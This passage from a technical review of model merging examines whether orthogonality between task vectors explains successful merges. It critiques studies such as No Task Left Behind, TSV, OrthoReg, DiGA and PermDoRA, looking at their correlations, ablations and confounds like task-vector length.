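The numerator is the length of the part of the task's update that acts in those output directions. The ratio is 1 if the whole update acts in those directions and 0 if none of it does. One can also compute the ratio between two tasks, and pairs with the same cosine can have different ratios. In the earlier small-matrix examples, $e_1e_1^\top$ has a cosine of 0 with both $e_1e_2^\top$ and $e_2e_1^\top$. Its ratio with $e_1e_2^\top$ is 1 because both change the same output, while its ratio with $e_2e_1^\top$ is 0 because they change different outputs.

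The eight tasks' ratios with the merged update, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 and correlated at 0.88 with the share of the gain each task kept. The digit tasks and the satellite tasks were well aligned with one another and with the merge, and they gained the most, while textures, cars and scenes were less aligned and gained less. If overlap between tasks were the main source of harm, one would expect the better-aligned tasks to gain less.

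With only eight points, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.46 to 0.98. That interval assumes independent tasks, so it is probably too narrow, because five of the eight belong to two groups of related tasks and are not fully independent. Differences in the task vectors' lengths could also produce some of the correlation. A longer task vector has more influence on the sum's strongest directions, which raises its alignment, and it also has more weight in the merged model.

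### Merging that keeps the shared directions

*No Task Left Behind* builds a merging method on this finding. The sum of several task updates usually has a few very strong directions, which tend to be those that several tasks share. Isotropic merging, or Iso-C, keeps these directions but stops them from dominating:

1. For each weight matrix, add up the task updates.
2. Decompose the sum into its input directions, output directions and singular values.
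3. Replace every singular value by their average and rebuild the matrix.
4. Add the result to the base weights, scaled by a coefficient chosen on held-out data.

Suppose two tasks each contribute $e_1e_1^\top$ and a third contributes $e_2e_2^\top$. Their sum has singular values 2 and 1. Iso-C sets both to 1.5, which keeps the shared direction but gives the third task's direction equal strength.

A variant called Iso-CTS also includes directions specific to single tasks. By default, it keeps the strongest 80% of the sum's directions. It removes the part of each task's update that lies along the retained output directions, then takes the same number of the strongest remaining directions from each task. Finally, it makes all the collected directions orthogonal to one another and gives them equal strength.

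The table gives average accuracy in per cent for CLIP ViT-B/16. TSV (Task Singular Vectors) is a rival method that makes the tasks' overlapping directions orthogonal before combining them.

| Model | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 61.3 | 59.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 75.4 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| TSV | 89.0 | 84.6 | 80.6 |
| Iso-C | 90.6 | 84.8 | 79.6 |
| Iso-CTS | 91.1 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
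| Separate specialists | 94.6 | 92.8 | 93.2 |

On eight tasks, task arithmetic keeps 51% of the average gain from fine-tuning and Iso-C keeps 90%, even though both methods start from the same task vectors and therefore the same pairwise angles.

The paper also changed the singular values gradually from those of task arithmetic to the flat ones of Iso-C. Alignment and accuracy rose together on all tasks. This is better evidence than the correlation across eight tasks, because it compares each task with itself. It doesn't isolate alignment as the cause, since flattening also changes how strongly each task contributes to the merge. It also doesn't show that overlap is desirable, because TSV does nearly as well by separating the overlapping directions.

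### All pairs of twenty tasks

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, ran the most direct test of the pairwise angle as a predictor. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks and merged all 190 pairs with each of five methods: task arithmetic, weight averaging, TSV, TIES and DARE. TIES removes the small entries of each task vector and resolves sign disagreements between vectors, while DARE drops entries at random and rescales the rest. For each pair, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned on that task, then averaged the two ratios.

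For each pair, they computed 28 measures before merging, covering task-vector angles and lengths, effective rank, overlap of the main directions, internal activations, and gradients of the loss. The table shows how seven of these measures correlate with the outcome for ViT-B/16.

| Measure | Task arithmetic | Averaging | TSV | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between task vectors | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.082 | −0.001 | 0.039 |
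| Distance between task vectors | −0.079 | −0.079 | −0.211 | −0.069 | −0.111 |
| Overlap of ten strongest output directions | 0.093 | −0.007 | −0.048 | 0.100 | −0.004 |
| Overlap of ten weakest input directions | 0.211 | 0.009 | −0.079 | 0.281 | −0.007 |
| Cosine between average activations | 0.146 | 0.366 | 0.521 | 0.030 | 0.372 |
| Cosine between weight gradients | 0.012 | 0.086 | 0.056 | −0.026 | 0.085 |
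| Distance between weight gradients | −0.099 | −0.257 | −0.111 | −0.061 | −0.246 |

The cosine between task vectors has no detectable relation to performance under any method. For task arithmetic, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.16 if we treat the pairs as independent, so a linear relation would explain at most about 2.5% of the variation. The overlap of output directions predicts performance hardly any better, even though alignment with the merged update had a correlation of 0.88 with performance in *No Task Left Behind*. The alignment measure compares a task with the sum of eight tasks rather than with one partner, and uses as many directions as are needed to reproduce that sum.

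Combining the measures gives better predictions. Zhou and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of all 28, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful measures towards zero, and tested it on pairs containing a task left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and the CLIP model. For ViT-B/16, the weight on the task-vector cosine was zero to three decimal places under all five methods. In the main comparison, dropping all five task-vector measures lowered the average correlation by about 0.01, while dropping the gradient measures lowered it by 0.13 to 0.15.

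They conclude that gradient alignment is the most basic sign that two models will merge well, but their results support a weaker claim. The useful gradient measures are distances, which are large whenever either gradient is long, and the cosine between gradients predicts almost as poorly as the cosine between task vectors. The size of the gradients may therefore matter more than their alignment.

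The distance between task vectors has a similar problem. In the combined predictor, a smaller distance went with better merging under every method, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a sign that the two tasks reached similar solutions. But

$$\|\tau_A-\tau_B\|^2 = \|\tau_A\|^2+\|\tau_B\|^2-2\,\tau_A\cdot\tau_B,$$

and for nearly orthogonal vectors the last term is small. Raising the cosine of two equally long vectors from 0 to 0.1 reduces their distance by 5%, and shortening both by 5% has the same effect. The distance therefore mostly records how far the two models moved from the base. The researchers also tried a training penalty that keeps models closer to the base, which raised merged performance by a modest 0.41 points on average. Shorter task vectors could account for that gain too.

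For a given pair, task arithmetic and weight averaging differ only in the scaling coefficient, which is 0.5 for averaging. Yet the activation cosine has a correlation of 0.366 with performance under one method and 0.146 under the other. Changing the coefficient can therefore change which measures predict success.

### Hidden states in language models

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied merges of language models that fail badly. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on eight GLUE tasks and merged all 28 pairs with five methods. They compared the loss of accuracy with four measures of conflict between the weights, including the cosine. They also compared it with the distance between the models' hidden states (their last-layer activations) on five inputs from each task.

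| Predictor | TIES | Averaging | DARE | SLERP | Task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between task vectors | 0.262 | 0.459 | 0.635 | 0.444 | 0.296 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

These are p-values, not correlations. With 28 pairs, they correspond to correlations of about 0.09 to 0.22 in absolute value for the cosine. For hidden-state similarity, the correlations are 0.5 to 0.6, except under DARE, where the correlation is 0.28. The p-values don't show whether the correlations are positive or negative. Cao, Ran and colleagues call the correlation for weight measures minimal but concede that they can't rule one out. A correlation of 0.2 in 28 pairs is compatible with a true value from −0.18 to 0.54.

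Their theory gives a reason to look at hidden states. If two specialists' hidden states are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the merged model's hidden state must be at least $\Delta/2$ from one of them. The full theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the specialists has the same low training loss. That assumption is hard to reconcile with merges that lose half their accuracy on a task, so the theorem only weakly supports the empirical result.

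A merged model's performance depends heavily on the individual tasks. When the researchers merged all eight models by simple averaging, accuracy fell 48% below the specialist's on WNLI, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and 26% below on QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. These two tasks also had the hidden states least like the others'. WNLI appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so one unusual task can strongly affect a correlation across pairs.

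Cao, Ran and colleagues agree with Zhou and colleagues about the cosine, but only partly about the distance between activations. In both studies, this distance predicts performance after weight averaging. Under DARE it is a reliable predictor only for the image models, and under TIES only for the language models.

### A single pair of reinforcement-learning models

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* examines one pair of LoRA specialists, both trained from Qwen3-8B to operate simulated apps in the AppWorld benchmark. One trained on the easiest tasks and the other on tasks of medium difficulty. The cosine between their task vectors was 0.06 to 0.10. Two merges of the pair completed 14.3% and 15.5% of 168 test tasks, compared with 16.1% for a model trained on both sets of tasks together. None of these differences was statistically significant.

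The paper uses the near-right angle to explain why the choice of merging method made no difference. But one pair of task vectors can't show a relation between angle and performance, and 168 tasks are too few to detect modest differences. Merging compared less favourably on a finer score, the share of each task's checks that the model passed. The merges averaged 0.45 and 0.46, compared with 0.54 for joint training and 0.52 for the medium-difficulty specialist alone. Both merges therefore scored lower than one of the specialists they combined, even though the edits were nearly orthogonal. The paper warns against drawing conclusions about capability from this score.

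The cosine between the specialists' task vectors rose from 0.002 after the first round of training to 0.103 after the ninth, while the vectors grew about fourfold in length. The cosine was low only when at least one specialist had barely trained. Choosing the checkpoints whose task vectors were closest to orthogonal would therefore have meant picking a weak specialist.

### What these comparisons leave open

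The studies measure different things, and few report a coefficient for the pairwise cosine.

| Study | Models | Merges | Predictor | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao, Truong and Lizarraga | GPT-2 Small, LoRA | 3 pairs | Cosine over matrices | Perplexity against joint training | 0.9998 |
| *No Task Left Behind* | CLIP ViT-B/16 | One merge of 8 models | Cosine with merged vector | Share of gain kept | No clear correlation |
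| *No Task Left Behind* | CLIP ViT-B/16 | One merge of 8 models | Subspace alignment | Share of gain kept | 0.88 |
| Zhou and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 190 pairs, 5 methods | Pairwise cosine | Accuracy relative to specialists | −0.001 to 0.082 |
| Cao, Ran and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 28 pairs, 5 methods | Pairwise cosine | Accuracy lost | About 0.09 to 0.22 in size |
| *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* | Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 1 pair, 2 methods | Pairwise cosine | Tasks completed | None possible |

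We would expect a weak correlation if the cosines hardly vary. Suppose the cosines in a collection of merges had a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9 with the harm from merging. If the same relation held but their standard deviation were only 0.03, the correlation would fall to 0.20, because the other causes of harm would be as large as before. A study of 28 pairs would probably miss a correlation that small, though one of 190 would usually detect it. So the null results show that the angle is a poor guide for choosing among ordinary task vectors, but not that two vectors at 45 degrees would merge as well as two at 90.

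The seven-task GLUE merges in *DivMerge* already showed that nearly orthogonal task vectors can still merge badly. Testing whether near-orthogonality is necessary for a good merge requires task vectors that are far from orthogonal.

Task difficulty complicates every comparison. If two specialists both reach 95% accuracy, one from a base of 70% and the other from 10%, a merge that keeps half of each gain scores 87% of the specialist's accuracy on the first task and 55% on the second. Measuring the share of the gain kept, as *No Task Left Behind* does, avoids this problem but becomes unstable when fine-tuning added little. With a gain of only 5 points, a 1-point error in the merged accuracy changes the result by 20 percentage points.

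Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, also found that updates survive merging better when the base model already knows more about the task. They argue that how well an update merges depends on the update itself rather than on the set of models in the merge. If they are right, a pairwise angle is the wrong kind of measure to predict merging success, because it depends on both updates. Zhou and colleagues disagree, because the measures that predict success change with the merging method. This shows that success depends on the method, but not that it depends on the partner. One could test whether the partner matters by splitting the variation among the 190 merges into a part due to each task and a part due to the pairing.

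Each of the 20 tasks appears in 19 of the 190 pairs. Pairs that share a task are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 190 independent observations.

The angle can also affect performance without correlating with it. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when people merge language models repeatedly, combining similar models tends to lead to stagnation, while combining dissimilar ones is riskier but can bring larger gains. If dissimilarity widens the range of results without changing their average, the correlation will be zero.

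Finally, angles vary with vector length, amount of training and subject matter, so comparing existing models can't fully separate the angle's effect from theirs. Separating them requires changing the angle while keeping the tasks, vector lengths and merging method fixed.

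## Experiments that force task vectors to be orthogonal

Some methods deliberately change the angles between task vectors, either during fine-tuning or just before the merge. If edits combine well because their task vectors are orthogonal, these methods should produce better merged models. Several do, with one improving results by more than 15 points. But they also change other things, such as the lengths of the task vectors or the strengths of their main directions, which could account for much of the improvement.

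### Orthogonality as a by-product

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* proposes a reason edits might be both orthogonal and independent. It treats each column of a weight matrix as a detector for one feature of the layer's input. A task uses a feature if the feature affects the model's output on that task's inputs. If no two tasks use the same feature, the model has what the paper calls task-feature specialisation.

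The paper proves that specialisation is sufficient for weight disentanglement, provided that the model's output changes linearly with its weights. Edit $j$ then changes the output on an input $x$ from task $t$ by

$$\tau_j\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) = \sum_k (\tau_j)_k\cdot\nabla_{w_k} f(x;\theta_0),$$

where $w_k$ is the column for feature $k$ and $(\tau_j)_k$ is the change that edit $j$ makes to it. If task $j$ uses feature $k$, task $t$ doesn't, so the gradient is zero. If task $j$ doesn't use feature $k$, training on $j$ leaves $w_k$ where it was, so $(\tau_j)_k$ is zero. Every term in the sum therefore vanishes.

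The two task vectors in this proof change different columns, so they are also orthogonal. Specialisation causes both the independence and the right angle, and the right angle does not itself cause the independence. The paper likewise states that orthogonality "should not be seen as a direct cause of disentanglement".

The paper also argues that specialisation makes the columns of the pretrained weights orthogonal, and that orthogonal columns are therefore a sign that a model's edits will combine well. The proof assumes that changing one of two correlated features changes the other, but features in the same layer don't affect each other, so this step fails. As evidence, the paper shows that the angles between columns in CLIP ViT-B/16 cluster sharply around 90 degrees. Random columns with 768 entries would do so too, with a standard deviation of about 2 degrees, so this is weak evidence of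 specialisation.

### A penalty that makes each update orthogonal inside

Real tasks share features, so the paper tries to produce disentanglement by another route. Its method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for each weight update $\Delta W$:

$$\mu\,\|\Delta W^\top\Delta W - I\|^2,$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when the columns of $\Delta W$ are at right angles to one another and each has length 1. This is orthogonality within one task's update. No other task appears in the formula, and each specialist trains alone.

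A second theorem is meant to show that the penalty promotes disentanglement even when tasks share features. Its proof assumes that the output gradients at all of a task's inputs point in nearly the same direction, so that the task vector can replace each of them. Under that assumption, an edit would shift a given output by a similar amount on every input, but a classifier has to respond differently to different inputs.

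The proof must then show that two tasks' updates are orthogonal to each other. Orthonormal columns (columns of length 1 at right angles) don't guarantee this, since two tasks could have the same update and a cosine of 1. The proof excludes such cases by treating the updates as independent random draws. But independent random matrices are nearly orthogonal anyway, and requiring orthonormal columns doesn't change their expected squared cosine.

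The penalty does have a direct effect on the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the update, the strengths of its separate directions. For a matrix with at least as many rows as columns, it equals

$$\mu\sum_i(\sigma_i^2-1)^2,$$

so it pushes every strength towards 1. This spreads the update evenly over many directions, which may be why the cosines between tasks fall. It also changes the length. A 768 × 768 update with all its singular values at 1 has a length of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28, while Zeng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning moved a whole CLIP model by only about 2. The paper describes the penalty as a limit on length, but for updates this short it pushes the length up.

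### What OrthoReg gained

The paper tested OrthoReg on the eight image tasks of Ilharco and colleagues, using several kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The specialists' accuracies are estimates, calculated by dividing the merged model's accuracy by its accuracy relative to the specialists.

| Fine-tuning | CLIP model | Merged, no penalty | Merged, OrthoReg | Specialists, no penalty | Specialists, OrthoReg |
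|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | ViT-B/32 | 70.3 | 73.4 | about 91 | about 78 |
| All weights | ViT-L/14 | 84.1 | 88.2 | about 94 | about 88 |
| Attention only | ViT-B/32 | 78.1 | 80.9 | about 90 | about 81 |
| Attention only | ViT-L/14 | 87.8 | 90.4 | about 94 | about 90 |
| LoRA on attention | ViT-B/32 | 73.8 | 76.0 | about 88 | about 88 |
| LoRA on attention | ViT-L/14 | 87.0 | 89.2 | about 93 | about 93 |

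The merged models improve by 2 to 4 points in every row. The paper puts more weight on relative accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy as a share of the specialists' accuracy. This rises to 100.08% for the fully fine-tuned ViT-L/14, which the paper interprets as a near-total absence of interference. But part of the rise comes from the specialists getting worse. Measured against the ordinary specialists, relative accuracy for ViT-L/14 rises from 89% to about 94%. For ViT-B/32, it rises from 78% to 94% on the paper's measure, but only to about 81% against the ordinary specialists.

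The LoRA results favour the method most, because the merged model improved and the specialists did not get worse. The gain depended on which layers had adapters. OrthoReg changed merged accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.8 points when only the feed-forward layers had adapters, and raised it by 2.0 to 4.2 points when all four attention matrices had them.

OrthoReg reduced the cosines between task vectors. Heatmaps show darker off-diagonal squares after training with the penalty, although the paper gives no numerical values. It describes several of the pairs trained without the penalty as highly similar, whereas Ilharco and colleagues called most pairs of the same eight tasks close to orthogonal. The paper doesn't relate the drop in a pair's cosine to the improvement in its merge, and no experiment changes the angle while holding the vectors' length fixed.

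The experiments on forgetting suggest that something other than the angle between tasks matters. Each experiment subtracts a single task vector, so there is no second vector for it to be orthogonal to, yet OrthoReg usually still helps. Its largest improvement, with at most a 5% relative loss of ImageNet accuracy, was on the attention-only ViT-L/14, where it lowered accuracy on the forgotten tasks from 24.9% to 14.7%.

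Even this comparison may reflect task vector length. The attention-only model without the penalty has exactly the same scores whether the permitted ImageNet loss is 5%, 10% or 20%, so the ImageNet limit can't have stopped it from forgetting more. The search had most likely reached its largest scaling coefficient. A longer task vector moves the model further at the same coefficient, and OrthoReg pushes short updates to become longer.

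### Training only the attention layers

The attention-only rows come from a simpler method, which Jin, Hou and colleagues proposed in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2025). It trains only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the input. In ViT-L/14, this means training 29% of the weights. The method doesn't impose orthogonality.

In the OrthoReg comparison, training only the attention layers raised merged accuracy by 7.8 points on ViT-B/32, 5.3 on ViT-B/16 and 3.7 on ViT-L/14. Adding OrthoReg's orthogonality penalty to full fine-tuning raised it by 3.1, 2.3 and 4.2 points. Attention-only training therefore helped more than twice as much as the penalty on two of the three models, and it lowered the specialists' accuracy by at most about one point.

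The attention-only task vectors were not especially close to orthogonal. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* reports clear correlations between tasks in the heatmaps for all the methods without the penalty. Combining attention-only training with the penalty gave the best merged models, so the penalty helps, but models can evidently merge well without first removing those correlations.

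### Separating the main directions of different tasks

Task Singular Vectors (TSV) offers much stronger evidence for orthogonalisation. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* places it among methods that look for interference in the individual directions of each weight matrix instead of the whole task vector. Crisostomi sets out the method in full. Write task $i$'s update to a matrix as

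$$\Delta_i = U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top,$$

where the columns of $U_i$ are its output directions, those of $V_i$ its input directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma_i$ holds the strengths. A few directions carry most of what a specialist learned. Keeping only 3% of them lowered the average accuracy of ViT-B/32 specialists by 1.5%.

To measure interference, one places all the tasks' output directions side by side in a matrix $U$ and their input directions in $V$, with all the strengths on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. The measure is

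$$\big\|(U^\top U - I)\,\Sigma\,(V^\top V - I)\big\|_1,$$

the sum of the absolute values of all entries. For two tasks, it reduces to the absolute entries of $U_1^\top\Delta_2V_1$ plus those of $U_2^\top\Delta_1V_2$. Each entry records how strongly one task's edit turns one of the other task's input directions into one of its output directions.

The ordinary inner product uses only some of the same entries:

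$$\langle\Delta_1,\Delta_2\rangle = \sum_a \sigma_a\,u_a^\top\Delta_2v_a.$$

The cosine includes only matched pairs of directions, and its positive and negative terms can cancel, so two updates can be orthogonal as flattened vectors and still score high on Crisostomi's measure. A score of zero, however, implies a cosine of zero.

However, a zero score doesn't guarantee independence. Two tasks score zero if their output directions are orthogonal, even if their input directions are the same. For example, the earlier edits $e_1e_1^\top$ and $e_2e_1^\top$ score zero, but the next layer can make their effects cancel.

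TSV merges models as follows:

1. For each weight matrix, decompose every task's update and keep its strongest $1/T$ of directions, where $T$ is the number of tasks.
2. Place the retained output directions side by side, and do the same for the input directions.
3. Replace each collection by the nearest one in which all directions are at right angles, a step called whitening.
4. Rebuild one update from the new directions and the original strengths, scale it and add it to the base model.

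If two tasks each keep one output direction and the two directions are 60 degrees apart, whitening rotates each by 15 degrees so that they are perpendicular.

On ViT-B/32 with eight tasks, TSV averaged 85.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for task arithmetic. Crisostomi also ran an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The values are accuracies relative to the specialists, in per cent.

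| Keep only the strongest directions | Whiten | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 76.5 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| Yes | No | 75.2 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| No | Yes | 82.6 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 92.3 | 87.9 | 84.3 |

Cutting each task to its strongest directions doesn't help by itself, but whitening those directions afterward adds 17 to 18 points. This is the best evidence that making tasks orthogonal improves a merge, because the two rows being compared use the same retained directions and strengths.

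Whitening without cutting the rank is a much weaker test than it appears. For a square $n\times n$ matrix, each $U_i$ is then a complete set of $n$ directions. No more than $n$ directions can be mutually orthogonal in $n$ dimensions, so eight complete sets can't be separated. Because each set is complete, $UU^\top = T\,I$, and whitening simply divides $U$ by $\sqrt{T}$. The same happens to $V$, which gives

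$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\,U\,\Sigma\,\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\,V^\top = \frac1T\sum_i\Delta_i.$$

This is the ordinary average of the updates, so in square attention matrices the method in the third row of the table changes only the scale. Its gain of 3 to 6 points must come from rescaling these matrices relative to other layers, or from the matrices that are not square.

### Whitening also weakens what tasks share

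Even with the rank fixed, whitening changes the merged update's singular values as well as the angles. After whitening, these values exactly equal the strengths of the directions retained from each task, whereas in a plain sum, directions that several tasks share add up.

Suppose two tasks make almost the same change, $\sigma uv^\top$. Plain addition gives it a strength of $2\sigma$. Whitening turns the two output directions away from each other until they are at a right angle, and does the same to the input directions. The merged update is then approximately

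$$\sigma\,(uv^\top + wz^\top),$$

where $w$ and $z$ are the directions in which the two tasks' output and input directions differed slightly. The shared change now has a strength of $\sigma$, which avoids applying the same edit twice. But the small difference between the tasks has grown to the same strength as what they had in common.

So the improvement could come from separating the tasks or from preventing a few shared directions from dominating. Isotropic merging, from *No Task Left Behind*, makes all the directions equally strong without first separating the tasks, and it was about as accurate as TSV on ViT-B/16. This suggests that much of TSV's gain is available without making the tasks orthogonal. The comparison isn't exact, because TSV preserves the differences in strength.

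TSV's large advantage doesn't hold for every kind of model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Yet Coupled*, merged five versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained for mathematics, programming, science questions, common sense and social reasoning. With LoRA adapters, TSV averaged 56.5%, slightly below task arithmetic's 57.3%. It did better on the three question-answering tests but lowered the mathematics score from 26.6% to 19.4%, close to the base model's 18.4%. With OFT, which fine-tunes a model by rotating its weights, TSV scored 56.2% and task arithmetic 54.0%.

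### Orthogonalising whole task vectors

Wang and colleagues' method, DiGA, comes closer to the popular explanation because it sets the cosine between flattened updates to zero. It first splits each matrix update into a part that rotates the pretrained directions and a part that contains everything else. These two parts are orthogonal by construction. Within each part, it then applies Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation to the five models' updates. This keeps the first update's direction and removes from each later update whatever lies along the earlier ones, so the result depends on the order of the models.

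DiGA averaged 59.2% on the LoRA adapters and 58.6% on the OFT models. These averages are 1.9 and 4.6 points above task arithmetic, and within about a point of the separate specialists.

Orthogonalisation can explain little of this if the updates were nearly orthogonal to begin with. With a cosine of 0.05, Gram–Schmidt turns the second of two updates by less than 3 degrees. Wang and colleagues do report noticeable cosines within the two parts, so the turns may be larger here. But DiGA also sets the length of the merged update, to

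$$(1+\bar c)\,\bar n,$$

where $\bar n$ is the average length of the separate updates and $\bar c$ their average cosine before orthogonalisation. Five orthogonal updates of equal length have a sum $\sqrt5$ times as long as each. DiGA would leave the direction of this sum unchanged and multiply it by $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$. This is task arithmetic with a coefficient in the range of 0.3 to 0.5 that Ilharco and colleagues found to work well. For edits that are already orthogonal, DiGA is therefore a way of choosing the scaling coefficient separately for each part of each matrix.

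*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), a method for merging LoRA adapters after training, also treats lengths and directions separately and makes the directions orthogonal. It is again unclear from the results which of the two changes matters.

Wang and colleagues also show that orthogonal parts can affect each other through the merging rule. When they scaled up only the non-rotational part, TIES also merged the unchanged rotational part differently, because it resolves sign disagreements based on the whole updates. Merging the parts separately gave a higher average score across a programming test and a mathematics test at every non-zero strength they tried. A rule that adds updates with fixed coefficients doesn't have this problem, because adding the parts separately gives the same total.

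### Edits that never overlap

Other methods impose a stricter separation. *CABS* (2025) prunes task vectors so that the entries it keeps don't overlap, which makes the vectors orthogonal. *LoRI* (2025) freezes the random matrix $A$ in each LoRA adapter and trains only $B$, so training can't pull the adapters' nearly orthogonal input directions together. But pruning also makes an edit sparser, and freezing $A$ restricts what the adapter can learn. Attributing a better merge to orthogonality therefore requires comparing the method with edits that have the same restrictions but can overlap.

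Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, make this kind of comparison. They worked with SDXL, a model that generates images from text, and trained one LoRA adapter for each of 30 concepts, such as a particular object. They then merged all 435 pairs in three ways:

- **Direct merge:** add the two adapters' outputs at each layer.
- **Dropout:** set a random half of each adapter's outputs to zero and double the rest. The two adapters have independent random masks, so both remain active on about a quarter of the outputs.
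- **Orthogonal dropout:** do the same, but give the second adapter exactly the outputs that the first one lost.

Orthogonal dropout makes the inner product of the two adapters' contributions to a layer exactly zero for every input, which is a much stricter condition than a cosine of zero between task vectors. Both dropout methods remove the same share of each adapter's output and preserve its average size, so comparing them isolates the effect of overlap.

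The researchers generated four images per pair with each method, using the same starting noise, and asked five people which of two images better represented both concepts.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Share preferring the second |
|---|---|---|
| Direct merge or dropout | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| Direct merge or orthogonal dropout | 81.3% | 18.7% |
| Dropout or orthogonal dropout | 47.3% | 52.7% |

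Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality does not observably improve how faithfully the images show the concepts. The result of 52.7% over 1,740 comparisons is a little over two standard errors from an even split, so a slight preference for orthogonal dropout may be real. But orthogonal dropout also scored slightly higher on all five automatic measures of image quality, and better image quality could explain a difference this small.

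They also report CLIP similarity scores above 0.91 and take these to mean that all three methods preserve the concepts equally well. Each score is for a pair of methods, so the scores apparently measure how similar the methods' images are to each other. Two images can be similar without either showing both concepts, so the user study is better evidence.

Direct merging produced the best images, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that interactions between adapters can improve quality. But in their control, ordinary dropout, the adapters can overlap and quality is still about as low as with orthogonal dropout. The loss must therefore come mainly from dropping outputs, not from preventing interaction.

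This null result may not generalise far, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the adapters' outputs overlapped before the intervention, and if the outputs were already nearly orthogonal, there was little interference to remove. The algorithm also draws new masks each time the network runs. SDXL builds an image in 40 steps, so over a whole image both dropout methods apply something close to the ordinary sum.

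### A null result that tests something else

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, report that geometry makes no difference to merged language-model adapters. They wanted to store knowledge about each subject in its own adapter so that an organisation could merge only those a given user may access. They used DoRA, a form of LoRA that represents an update's length and direction separately, and merged adapters for two or three topics from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

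The main experiment compares averaging the updates themselves with averaging their directions and lengths separately. Accuracy for pairs of topics was 0.53% with both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.24% and 1.23% on Mistral-7B.

Neither method makes the adapters orthogonal, and the experiment is closer to a test of scaling than of angles. If two updates have equal lengths, the two methods' averages point in the same direction, whatever the angle between the updates, and differ only in length. With a cosine of 0.15, averaging directions and lengths separately gives an update about 1.3 times as long as the other method does.

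Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.147 for LoRA adapters on Llama, an angle of about 82 degrees, and 0.097 on Mistral. These measurements contradict their explanation for the agreement, which is that the updates are nearly collinear, or point almost the same way.

The accuracies are also too low to reveal a difference. On three of the topics, Llama answered 0.66% of questions correctly without a topic adapter and 12.4% with the right one. The merged models scored about 0.5%, so they apparently kept none of this improvement. With both methods failing this completely, their scores would be similar whether or not the angles between task vectors matter.

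*PermDoRA* also states that small shifts in angle don't improve performance. The average cosines it compares, 0.147 for LoRA and 0.156 for DoRA, correspond to angles half a degree apart. One analysis orthogonalises a pair of adapters with Gram–Schmidt and reports a loss of about 2.8 after merging them, but it doesn't report the loss from merging the same pair without orthogonalisation. The paper therefore provides almost no evidence about whether larger angles would help.

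### Separating the angle from everything else

The table sets out what each experiment changed. Gains are in percentage points over ordinary task arithmetic, except where stated.

| Method | What it makes orthogonal | What else it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrthoReg, full fine-tuning | Columns within one task's update | Length, singular values, specialists' accuracy | 2.3 to 4.2 |
| Attention-only training | Nothing | Which weights training can change | 3.7 to 7.8 |
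| TSV, CLIP ViT-B/32 | Main input and output directions of different tasks | Rank, strength of shared directions | 15.8 to 17.5, relative to specialists |
| TSV, Llama-3.1-8B | The same | The same | −0.8 (LoRA), 2.1 (OFT) |
| DiGA, Llama-3.1-8B | Flattened parts of different tasks' updates | Length, separate merging of two parts | 1.9 (LoRA), 4.6 (OFT) |
| Orthogonal dropout, SDXL | Adapters' outputs at each layer | Nothing beyond its dropout control | Little or none over the control |
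| *PermDoRA* averaging | Nothing | Length of the merged update | None |

The best positive evidence, from TSV, and the best null result, from orthogonal dropout, don't necessarily conflict. TSV's large gains come from merging eight or more fully fine-tuned models, where overlap in shared directions can accumulate across many tasks. Orthogonal dropout was tested on pairs of adapters, and Ilharco and colleagues had already found that pairs lose very little when merged without orthogonalisation. Separating tasks may help only when enough of them rely on the same strong directions.

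Two controls that require no new fine-tuning could narrow this down further. To test whether OrthoReg works by evening out the strengths, one could equalize the singular values of ordinary task vectors after training, then merge them without changing their directions. For DiGA, one could compare its result with the plain sum of the updates, scaled to the same length.

For TSV, one could whiten only partly, turning the tasks' directions a quarter, a half or three quarters of the way towards right angles. Resetting the merged update's singular values to the same fixed list at each stage would keep its rank, its length and the strengths of its directions constant, so only the directions would change. If accuracy rose steadily as the tasks separated, the benefit would have come from orthogonality; if accuracy barely changed, it would have come from limiting the strength of what the tasks share.

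## What two added edits do to a model's outputs

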